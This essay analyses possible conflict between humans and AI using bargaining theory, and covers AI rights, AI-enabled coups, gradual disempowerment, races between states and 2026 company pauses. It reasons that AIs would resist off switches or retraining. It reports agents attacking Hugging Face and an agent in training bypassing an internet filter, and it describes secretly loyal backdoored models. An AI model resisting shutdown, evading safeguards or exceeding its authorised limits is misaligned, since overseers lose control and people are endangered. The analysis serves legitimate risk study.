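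The same rule applies to pessimists. MIRI says nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments take strong action soon. These views are compatible because they think the machine's need for resources is predictable even though its exact plans are not. Their estimate is therefore only as reliable as their arguments about what the machine would want. Anyone who thought the future strictly unknowable would have to reject both this estimate and every promise of peace.

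The contradiction is almost explicit in Yudkowsky's 1998 comment. He wrote that he couldn't model the singularity and didn't know whether singularities upgrade mortal races or "disassemble us for spare atoms", yet he answered yes when he asked whether it was a good thing. In 2007, Hughes noticed the same habit in others. When he pressed believers in the singularity, they admitted that it might be a catastrophe but still wanted to go full speed ahead. He attributed this to a bias that he thought the movement shared with religious groups expecting the end of the world. Kuipers was more consistent. After saying that his machine's state by the end of the weekend would be unimaginable, he wrote that it might destroy humanity on purpose, destroy it by accident or leave, and didn't say which was most likely.

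Vinge mostly avoided the contradiction too, because he never promised a good outcome. In 1993 he listed physical extinction as one possibility, and cited nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer needed citizens. In 1998 he told David Brin that his version of the singularity unfortunately did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". The danger he described in most detail came from people. He imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to finish would win for ever. As their spies reported the other side's progress, both would take bigger and bigger risks in the final hours, which he thought might be "a real extinction event".

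## How a rapid shift in power can cause conflict

Vinge's two racing states would take bigger and bigger risks because each believed the first to finish would win forever. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in ordinary wars, where one side sometimes attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Their explanation doesn't require either side to be cruel or mistaken, and several writers have recently applied it to humans and AI.

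### Why a bargain usually beats a fight

Suppose two sides dispute a pot of resources. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each side can expect 40% of the pot from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. Unequal sides also have splits they would both prefer to war. If one has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72% from war and its opponent 8%, which leaves 20% to bargain over.

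Some things can't be split, such as sole control of a machine. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could toss a coin instead of fighting. Each would then have an even chance of winning the whole prize, rather than the four-fifths of it left after a fight. But the loser might refuse to hand the prize over. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but achieves little if the loser can ignore the ruling.

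War is therefore a puzzle, because there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why the sides might still fail to reach one. Each side may have private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may agree on the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a promise.

### Private information

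Suppose an AI is either weak, with a 30% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70% chance. The AI knows which it is, but humans don't, and they think it is 80% likely to be weak. If war would again destroy a fifth of the pot, a weak AI would accept 24% and a strong one would demand at least 56%.

Humans can guarantee peace by offering the AI 56% and keeping 44%. If they offer 24%, they keep 76% when the AI is weak but have to fight when it is strong, which gives them about 66% on average. The low offer is therefore better for them, despite a one-in-five chance of war. A strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

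Powell thinks private information explains some wars much better than others. Fighters usually learn how strong their opponents are within a few years, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten. In the 1930s, Britain made growing concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted. After it became more certain about him, it went to war because it had concluded that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to give. If uncertainty were the only obstacle to a deal, learning more should have made peace easier.

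### A promise that the stronger side would break

Powell's main result is that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even when both sides know all the facts. In an example with invented numbers, humans and machines share one unit of resources in each of two periods. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 units for every period that remains. Humans would win a fight now with probability 0.8, and the winner takes the resources of both periods. Fighting now is therefore worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 to humans and 2 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the machines.

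Now suppose that humans' chance of winning will fall to 0.1 in the next period:

1. A fight in the next period would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the machines, so they would then concede at most 0.2.
2. The most they can give humans in the current period is the whole unit.
3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, which is less than 1.4, so humans fight now.

The result changes if humans expect to lose less of their strength.

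| Humans' chance next period | Most the machines will then concede | Most that waiting is worth to humans | What humans do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Fight now |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Gain nothing by fighting |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Can accept a peaceful deal |

When humans' chance of winning falls to 0.1, fighting leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. Suppose the machines offered humans 0.9 now and 0.6 later. Humans would get 1.5 in total instead of the 1.4 they would get by fighting now, and the machines would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But in the second period the machines could get 0.8 by fighting, so they would have no reason to accept the agreed 0.4. Humans can foresee this and refuse the offer, even if the machines are sincere when they make it. This is called the commitment problem, and it hurts the machines because they are about to become stronger and can't bind themselves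 not to use their strength.

Under Powell's general condition, war follows if the amount the growing side can secure by fighting rises by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is the resources left after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting now. In the example, the amount the machines can secure rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6, while the surplus is 2 − 1.4 − 0.2 = 0.4, so war follows. If humans' chance falls only to 0.5, the machines gain 0.2 and a deal is possible.

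The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the game lasts for eight periods. If humans' chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.1 after the first period and stays there, fighting at once is worth 5.6 to them, while waiting is worth at most 2.4. If their chance instead falls by 0.1 each period and reaches 0.1 only in the eighth, waiting can be worth as much as 6. The machines end up just as strong in both cases, but in the slower one, no single period's shift is larger than what peace would save.

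A period here is the time the two sides need to reach a new agreement. If new generations of AI systems began arriving every few weeks while negotiations still took months, a gradual rise in capability would look sudden to the negotiators.

A side that knows it has almost no chance of winning surrenders without fighting. If humans' chance of winning were only 0.05 in the two-period game, fighting would be worth 2 × 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.1 to them, and they would do better to surrender everything. War is most likely while the declining side can still win but expects to lose that ability soon. Peace after that may only mean that one side is too weak to object. The example assumes that the machines would accept a surrender, and people who expected to die either way would have much less reason to give in.

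Powell also describes how war can start without any shift in power. Suppose humans' chance of winning stays at 0.8. They could keep up to 0.9 of each unit in a peaceful deal, while fighting would give them 0.7 a period. But if they had to use 0.3 a period to guard against the machines, peace would leave them with at most 0.6, and they might fight to end the need for guarding.

### Whether AI and humanity would bargain

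The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate other agents' decisions, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because a theory of strategy doesn't apply to a contest as uneven as one between people and ants. His argument therefore doesn't cover the one-sided contest MIRI describes.

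Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win a war. They have never fought, nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory, and biological weapons may do nothing to software. People may also assume that machines will always be docile and put their own chance of winning at 100%. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing, people that confident would expect to get 80% of the total by fighting, so they would offer the AI at most 20%. An AI that gave itself a better than 25% chance of winning would refuse, because it would expect to get more than 20% by fighting.

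He also expects AI to bring power shifts larger and faster than any in history. Some scholars argue that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it, even though armies and railways take years to build. AI systems, by contrast, improve as companies add data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may help build their successors.

The hardest bargains would be about power itself. Accepting an off switch or a limit on self-improvement would weaken an AI in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares such disputes to the struggle over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have an advantage in the next conflict. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes reconciling the switch with AI rights through due process and a balancing of rights. A fair hearing before any shutdown would make the switch easier to accept, but the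 AI would still need to trust people to keep holding hearings once they had the switch.

Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to limit. Armies often spare each other's cities partly because both sides have cities to lose. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points, and observed that enemies can respect them without discussing them. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Even if both sides wanted a small war, they might not find a limit that each expected the other to respect.

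Goldstein proposes many remedies. Researchers could measure AI capabilities better, and governments could cap how fast they grow or stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. People could give the machines a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or admit them to democratic politics. Some of these ideas conflict. He wants AI systems to analyse information as people do, so both sides agree about the odds, but he also suggests building them to think very differently from one another, so they can't easily join forces. A separate territory would set a geographic limit on a war, but the machines could also use it as a base.

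The cap deals most directly with Powell's problem because it slows the shift in power. But people would have to impose it early, because an AI already strong enough to bargain would have the same reason to resist a cap as an off switch.

### Letting AI systems own things

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the fact that AI systems are legally property, so their owners may switch them off or retrain them at will. A company whose model shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. A capable model with different goals would expect this and try to prevent it, and governments would probably side with the company. The paper models each side's choice as a game, in which each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

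| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of legal punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

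Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. In their game, this right would force humans who attack a peaceful AI to leave it some of what they would otherwise gain. The amount must be more than 1,000, or the AI would do better to fight back. It must also be less than 2,000, or humans would do better to leave the AI alone, and then the AI could gain by attacking them. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit would fall to 999, and no amount would work. Since the right only moves value from one side to the other, the AI would also expect people to withdraw it whenever that suited them.

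Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce small contracts, and Salib and Goldstein argue that billions of them would eventually make peace worth far more than victory.

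Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the trap of a rising power because it benefits both sides. In this model, trade does so only if it adds enough to make up for the shift in power. Suppose trade adds to the pot in every peaceful period, and war would end the trade. In the two-period example, where humans' chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.1, peace becomes possible if trade adds at least 0.1 to each period. In the eight-period version with the sudden fall, trade has to add at least 0.4, because the machines' future advantage lasts longer.

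Trade must also stay valuable after the machines become stronger. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work useful long after AI systems are better at everything, though they accept that this would fail if the machines ran short of something people need to live, such as energy. They suggest that a very capable AI might solve the shortage by building fusion reactors. That is possible, but an AI can profit from taking resources even when trade with their owner is worthwhile, as the earlier example of land with enough sunlight to run a fifth of a machine shows.

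Salib and Goldstein also concede that the rights would leave two stable outcomes, lasting cooperation and mutual attack, since a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. They think legal rights would help make both sides expect cooperation, because passing such a law would show the machines that people meant to cooperate. This claim is weaker than the claim that trade makes war irrational, and it is easier to defend.

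One objection to giving an AI property rights is that it could buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that war would be more attractive than trade only if the AI could win with almost no losses or risk, and that its rights could be legally withdrawn if it armed itself. This answers the fear that a rich AI would attack people, but people might also attack the AI because its wealth was growing. If property rights make AIs powerful sooner, they speed up the shift in power that gives people a reason to fight early.

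Other papers from 2026 disagree about whether any such arrangement could last. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes to give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and of the computers it needs. The paper argues that a superintelligence would keep to the agreement even if it only pretended to share human values, partly because the same rights would protect AI systems from one another. That is a good reason for machines to respect each other's property, but it would protect people only if the machines couldn't agree on a rule that excluded people.

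*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also favours cooperation but warns that people can't enforce it once AI surpasses them. It says the conditions for cooperation are missing today because even developers can't see what an AI system is aiming at, and the system has no reason to think that people care about its welfare and no remedy if they break an agreement.

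*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a simpler game and reaches a bleaker result. Humans either trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. Otherwise, humans expect a betrayal and shut the AI down first. With only these choices, humans can't offer the AI a larger share to keep the peace, which is how most of the bargains in Powell's theory work.

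### Whether each side can act as one

These models mostly treat humanity as one player and AI as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this for the first human-level AI because it might run as millions of copies with identical goals, and its success might draw investment away from rivals. In his own paper, Goldstein makes a weaker claim. He thinks the theory covers any group of AI systems that can fight together, whether they are copies, a company or a government. Such a group might begin with strikes, then pool money, and later use force to protect its members.

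The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this, since about 700 agents worked together without any government. But a group needs less organisation to attack than to keep a treaty, because keeping a treaty requires stopping its own members from breaking it. AI systems that could coordinate well enough to fight but not well enough to restrain one another would be especially hard to bargain with.

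A bargain also depends on each side keeping the same goals until its promises fall due. A company may retrain a model after a few months or replace it with a successor that is not committed to the deal. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent over longer tasks, which is another reason to doubt that an AI would keep a long-term promise. An AI whose goals drift might be less likely to carry out a long plan of conquest, but people would also have less reason to believe its promises.

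Divisions among humans can also make conflict more likely. As Salib and Goldstein note, a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. The company may therefore take a risk that humanity as a whole would refuse. Powell shows that the same can happen within a country, where factions that can't make binding promises to each other may start a war that a united government would have avoided.

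*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments that humans can't, and use them to bargain with each other. In the two-period example, there would be no reason for war if the machines could bind themselves to accept 0.4 in the second period. But people would have to verify the commitment, which is difficult if they can't read a machine's reasoning. The ability to make binding commitments would also make threats more credible. A machine could bind itself to fight unless it received nearly everything, and people would then have to choose between giving in and fighting.

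### States racing for superintelligence

In his 1998 reply to Anders Sandberg, Vinge called a hard takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly developments. He also feared nuclear war, but agreed with Sandberg that such physical disasters would probably have little effect on technical progress. He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. It treats the commitment problem as the more important cause. A state on the verge of superintelligence could promise to share the benefits, but its rivals could not enforce the promise afterwards.

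Vinge's detail that both states expected a final victory matters a great deal. Suppose two states are equally strong, and one expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 once its rival has a superintelligence. If each side still loses 0.1 a period by fighting, that state's choice between fighting now and waiting depends on how long its rival's advantage would last.

| Periods at stake | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting is worth |
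|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 2.05 |

A state that believes it would fall behind for good has a reason to attack, even if that belief is wrong, whereas a state that expects to catch up soon can wait. Leaders who tell the public that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world forever may therefore make war more likely, even if they are wrong.

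Nuclear weapons discourage an early attack by making war more destructive. If each state lost 0.4 a period by fighting, an immediate attack would be worth only 0.8 over eight periods, while waiting could be worth up to 4.15. But a superintelligence might find a way to disable the other side's missiles. If the leading state could then fight without losses, waiting would be worth at most 1.35 to its rival. That is still better than an immediate attack, but over twenty periods attacking would be worth slightly more than waiting. A state that expected nuclear deterrence to stop working might therefore attack before anyone had built such a machine.

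A state falling behind might also choose sabotage over war. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. Damaging a rival's data centres could similarly delay its superintelligence. If the leading state expected this, it might slow down to avoid an attack, and neither side would have to fight.

This kind of deterrence works only if the rival can see how close the leader is to success. A reactor is large and takes years to build, but better software can double what a data centre achieves without changing how it looks from outside. A rival that feared acting too late would have to strike early, perhaps at a project that was nowhere near success. The leading state would then have to decide quickly whether the attack was meant to delay its research or to begin a war.

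## Who would control the outcome

A state that attacks a rival to stop it from building a superintelligence assumes that it matters who builds one first. Someone who thinks the world after a singularity is strictly unknowable can't assume this. As Bostrom pointed out in 1998, such a person would also have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

People need very little knowledge to have a reason to try to influence the outcome, though. If a government thinks an inexpensive law would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, it should probably pass the law, even though it would still know almost nothing more about the future. Only the strongest version of Vinge's wall rules out estimating even a one-point difference.

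The belief that nobody can predict the world after the singularity can do harm. Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions ended as soon as someone made that claim, and that treating the singularity as destiny made people feel helpless. Damien Broderick, who quoted him in the 1998 debate, warned that people who put off the analysis because it seemed too frightening or too silly would lose the chance to stay in control.

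### What people decide before the avalanche

Vinge said people are free to set the initial conditions of the singularity. He compared it to an avalanche, because even the largest avalanche starts with something small.

If AI progress is like a controlled avalanche, faster progress would leave people with some control, but they would have to use it earlier. Ski patrols set off avalanches with explosives before the lifts open. They can't say where any particular block of snow will stop, but they choose when the slope gives way and make sure nobody is standing under it. They have to decide all this beforehand, because they can't control the snow once it is moving.

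*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the technological and political history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

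If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course in less time. But AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up elections, court cases or human learning. The paper compares this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

According to the paper, some solutions will probably be available only beforehand, and its main example is an agreement to share power. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning complete control of the world. Both might prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for everything. But once one of them knows it will win, it would be giving up half the world for nothing. The two therefore have to agree before either knows it will win, and they need a way to enforce the agreement later. Otherwise they will face the commitment problem that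 can lead to preventive war.

Other preparations make it harder for anyone to take complete control. The paper recommends spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. Governments could start on both today, but doing so would be much harder once one company or country was far ahead.

### What a lead is worth

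Suppose two companies' AI systems improve at the same rate, and one company is six months ahead. Its advantage depends on how much the systems improve in six months.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed for an eightfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 36 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 18 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 12 months |
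| 2 months | 8 times | 6 months |

The rival is never more than six months behind and improves just as quickly as the leader, but faster progress by both is enough to turn the leader's modest advantage into a large one.

If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's advantage also increases over time. In the earlier example with r = 2, a leader six months ahead has 1.5 times its rival's capability at the end of the first year and 3 times after 21 months. Ord therefore expects recursive self-improvement to make it more likely that the winner takes all.

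Advantages in AI research might also bring a much larger workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the number of AI workers companies could run is growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls to about a tenth. If AI systems did as much research as all human researchers at the start of a year, and their number grew at this rate, the combined research effort would be about 13 times as large by the end. Discoveries might not increase nearly as much, but whoever owned the chips would control almost all of that effort.

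In practice, leads are often short. The AI Futures Project estimated that no company in 2025 led by more than two months. For a two-month lead to become an eightfold advantage, the leader's capability would have to double every 20 days. A rival might also steal the leader's model or copy its methods. And if the leader's advantage is running eight times as many AI workers on each chip, a rival with eight times as many chips can run the same number of workers.

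Ord lists several possible restrictions on self-improvement, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month. If regulators held everyone to one doubling a year, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of 1.4 again. But if the limit applied only to the leader, it would soon lose its lead. A rival with an eighth of the leader's capability that kept doubling every two months would catch up in just over seven months. A company may therefore sincerely want a limit for the whole industry but refuse to adopt one alone.

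### Seizing power with AI

A would-be dictator has always needed other people's help. In 2025, the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, and described three ways it might happen:

- *Open loyalty*: the head of a government or company replaces soldiers, officials or staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- *Secret loyalty*: someone inside an AI company trains its models to serve him while they appear to serve their users. The models might then spread through the army and the civil service before anyone noticed.
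- *Exclusive access*: a small group keeps the most capable systems to itself and uses them to plan, break into computers or design weapons.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 officers, and each of them independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 agree is about 12%. If the plotter replaces them with 20 copies of one AI system that has the same 10% chance of refusing, the copies will probably all make the same choice, and the chance that all 20 agree rises to about 90%. Real officers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but an army of identical copies would lack one of the main safeguards against a coup.

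Military competition may weaken this safeguard even where nobody is planning a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that countries in an arms race have strong incentives to speed up decisions by removing people from them. It suggests that a country might be safer if even a hostile state kept people in charge of its weapons, since a fully autonomous system could pursue a military objective without compassion. It also asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for people to disobey.

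Vinge noticed a civilian version of the problem in 1993, while recommending software to help teams work together over a network, for instance by keeping a group's attention on its task. He added that in a political meeting, such automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". Who decides which proposal comes up next may not matter much among engineers who all want their bridge to stand up, but in a parliament, whoever writes that rule into the software can keep an unwelcome proposal from ever coming to a vote.

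Solving the alignment problem wouldn't prevent a coup. I. J. Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to be docile, but a docile machine could obey one person at everyone else's expense. The two dangers are connected, because a plotter who replaced all his human helpers with AI systems would have nobody left to check what those systems were doing. If he was wrong about their loyalty, the systems would end up with the power he had seized.

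Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most powerful abilities. The people best placed to take these precautions run AI companies and governments, and some of them might one day be tempted to seize power themselves. That is another reason to adopt the precautions early, before anyone knows who would benefit from not having them.

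### Losing influence without a fight

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

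In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people producing things for other people. If AI systems did nearly all the work, people would no longer earn most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

Each step toward dependence on machines could seem reasonable to whoever took it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose customers to one that didn't. Students would avoid training for jobs that machines might soon do, which would leave fewer skilled people and make the machines more necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that once AI sets the pace of business, people need still more AI to keep up with it. Eventually they might be unable to switch the systems off without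 shutting down the economy, just as they can't turn off the power grid today without enormous harm.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while they lose influence over what the economy does. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 70. Some years later, it produces 1,400 and people consume 140. They consume twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70% to 10%, and the other 90% might go to purposes no human chose. In absolute disempowerment, people can't obtain what they need to live, because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

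Governments might stop needing people too. Today they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that mistreats the population risks losing the loyalty of its troops, who come from that population. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that runs on AI to a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft, explain and implement laws. Eric Drexler suggested that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens, but in this scenario citizens would become unnecessary to the state without anyone deciding that they were.

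*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but exaggerates it, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty despite the oil. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose governments have shared much of the oil money with their citizens while giving them little say in how the country is run. They are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters, since it was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a government stopped needing either.

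Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might change culture by removing a limit on the harm that ideologies can do. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its believers had nobody left to spread it. If AI systems could keep an idea in circulation by themselves, it could do much more damage and survive. Their example of an idea that machines can easily reproduce is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies later imitated the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the copying, so it is only a weak illustration of their concern.

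People might hope to use one of these systems to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job. The state would then gain power over the people who depended on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only shift the burden onto the state, which would itself be under pressure to rely less on people.

The warning applies to the remedy in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, which proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would also give governments income that didn't depend on citizens. If the money went into the general budget, the tax could speed up the loss of incentive it was meant to prevent. Paying the money directly to citizens, under a rule that a government couldn't easily change, would reduce this problem.

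Gradual disempowerment would involve a conflict of interests but no fight. People as a whole could end up with little influence over their future even if no AI system sought power and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### Whether people could take control back

Some legal scholars think politics can deal with the problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company, the A-corp, through which AI systems could act and courts could hold them liable. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would hasten human disempowerment. It replies that AI will become increasingly important to the economy with or without them, that governments can redistribute the gains, and that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

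This reply partly assumes what is in dispute, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep the vote while it loses its effect. But they haven't shown that voters need economic power to have influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do relatively little paid work, yet few governments dare to cut their pensions. However, pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, so it is less clear how well their influence would last if hardly anyone worked.

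Such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions that assumption. The criticism is fair, because a financial crash, a public backlash or a serious accident could interrupt the process. People might use the time to change course, but only if they still had the means to do so.

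Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, concentrate on those means. They divide permanent disempowerment into three steps, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. People transfer important decisions to AI systems.
2. They lose meaningful influence over what happens.
3. They lose every realistic way of getting it back.

Delegating a task to a machine is only the first step toward losing control of it, because people may keep the right to overrule the system, something to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations has given up very little control if its staff could take over again next week.

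The third step can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose the hospital stops training people to schedule operations by hand, and each year a tenth of the employees who still know how leave. After seven years, fewer than half are left. The hospital still has the legal right to switch the system off, but it becomes steadily less able to use that right. Regular drills would reveal the loss early enough to fix it, though they would reduce efficiency somewhat. A hospital with no competitors could easily accept that, but a company in a price war might not.

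### When competition leaves nobody in charge

Vinge wrote, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings a large economic, military or even artistic advantage.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this might happen. In its scenario, governments recognise that automation is taking control away from people and agree to limit it. But any country that breaks the agreement gains a decisive advantage, and the economies of those that keep to it shrink. People don't revolt, because automation makes their lives better at first and resistance later seems pointless.

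This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between humans and AI in the previous section. It is a serious objection to the idea that people will choose the outcome, because a race can produce a result that none of the competitors wanted. But Vinge's argument is mainly about whether a singularity will happen. Even if a ban only let someone else get there first, the outcome could depend greatly on who they were, how careful they were and whether they got there five years later.

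The two main dangers also call for opposite remedies, because spreading advanced AI widely makes it harder for anyone to seize power but also harder for everyone to slow down. The plotter in the coup example needs all 20 officers, so a single refusal can stop him. A single refusal can also wreck an agreement among 20 AI developers to pause. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all 20 will do so is only about 12%, compared with 81% for two developers.

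An agreement might avoid this trade-off if its members could verify one another's conduct and punish cheating. Twenty developers under one enforceable rule could be safer in both respects than two developers with no such rule. But they would need an enforcer, and that role might become the most tempting position from which to seize power.

### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Vinge would have expected this, since a promise to stop is hardest to keep when competitors are close.

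Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work later that year. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

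OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

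These pauses are evidence that a company can stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop for long, because each company chose what to pause and kept the right to decide when it was safe to continue.

A pause also sets a company back further as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, a company that pauses for two weeks falls about 8% behind where it would have been. The gap is about 15% if capability doubles every two months, and 50% if it doubles every two weeks. OpenAI paused only part of its work, so it probably fell less than 8% behind. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have a much stronger reason to keep going.

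On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator inside a company can discover things that outsiders would not see, but admitting one doesn't oblige the company to slow down. The other two steps depend on rivals cooperating, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

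The White House accord of 29 September involved more companies. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. An auditor's warning to the board or the public might still help, if the company let the auditor see enough.

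The United States and China promised even less, though an agreement between them could matter more than any of these. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and begin what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the plan, which set the next exchange for November at the latest. The plan commits the two governments to talk, but not to limit what their companies build or let anyone inspect it.

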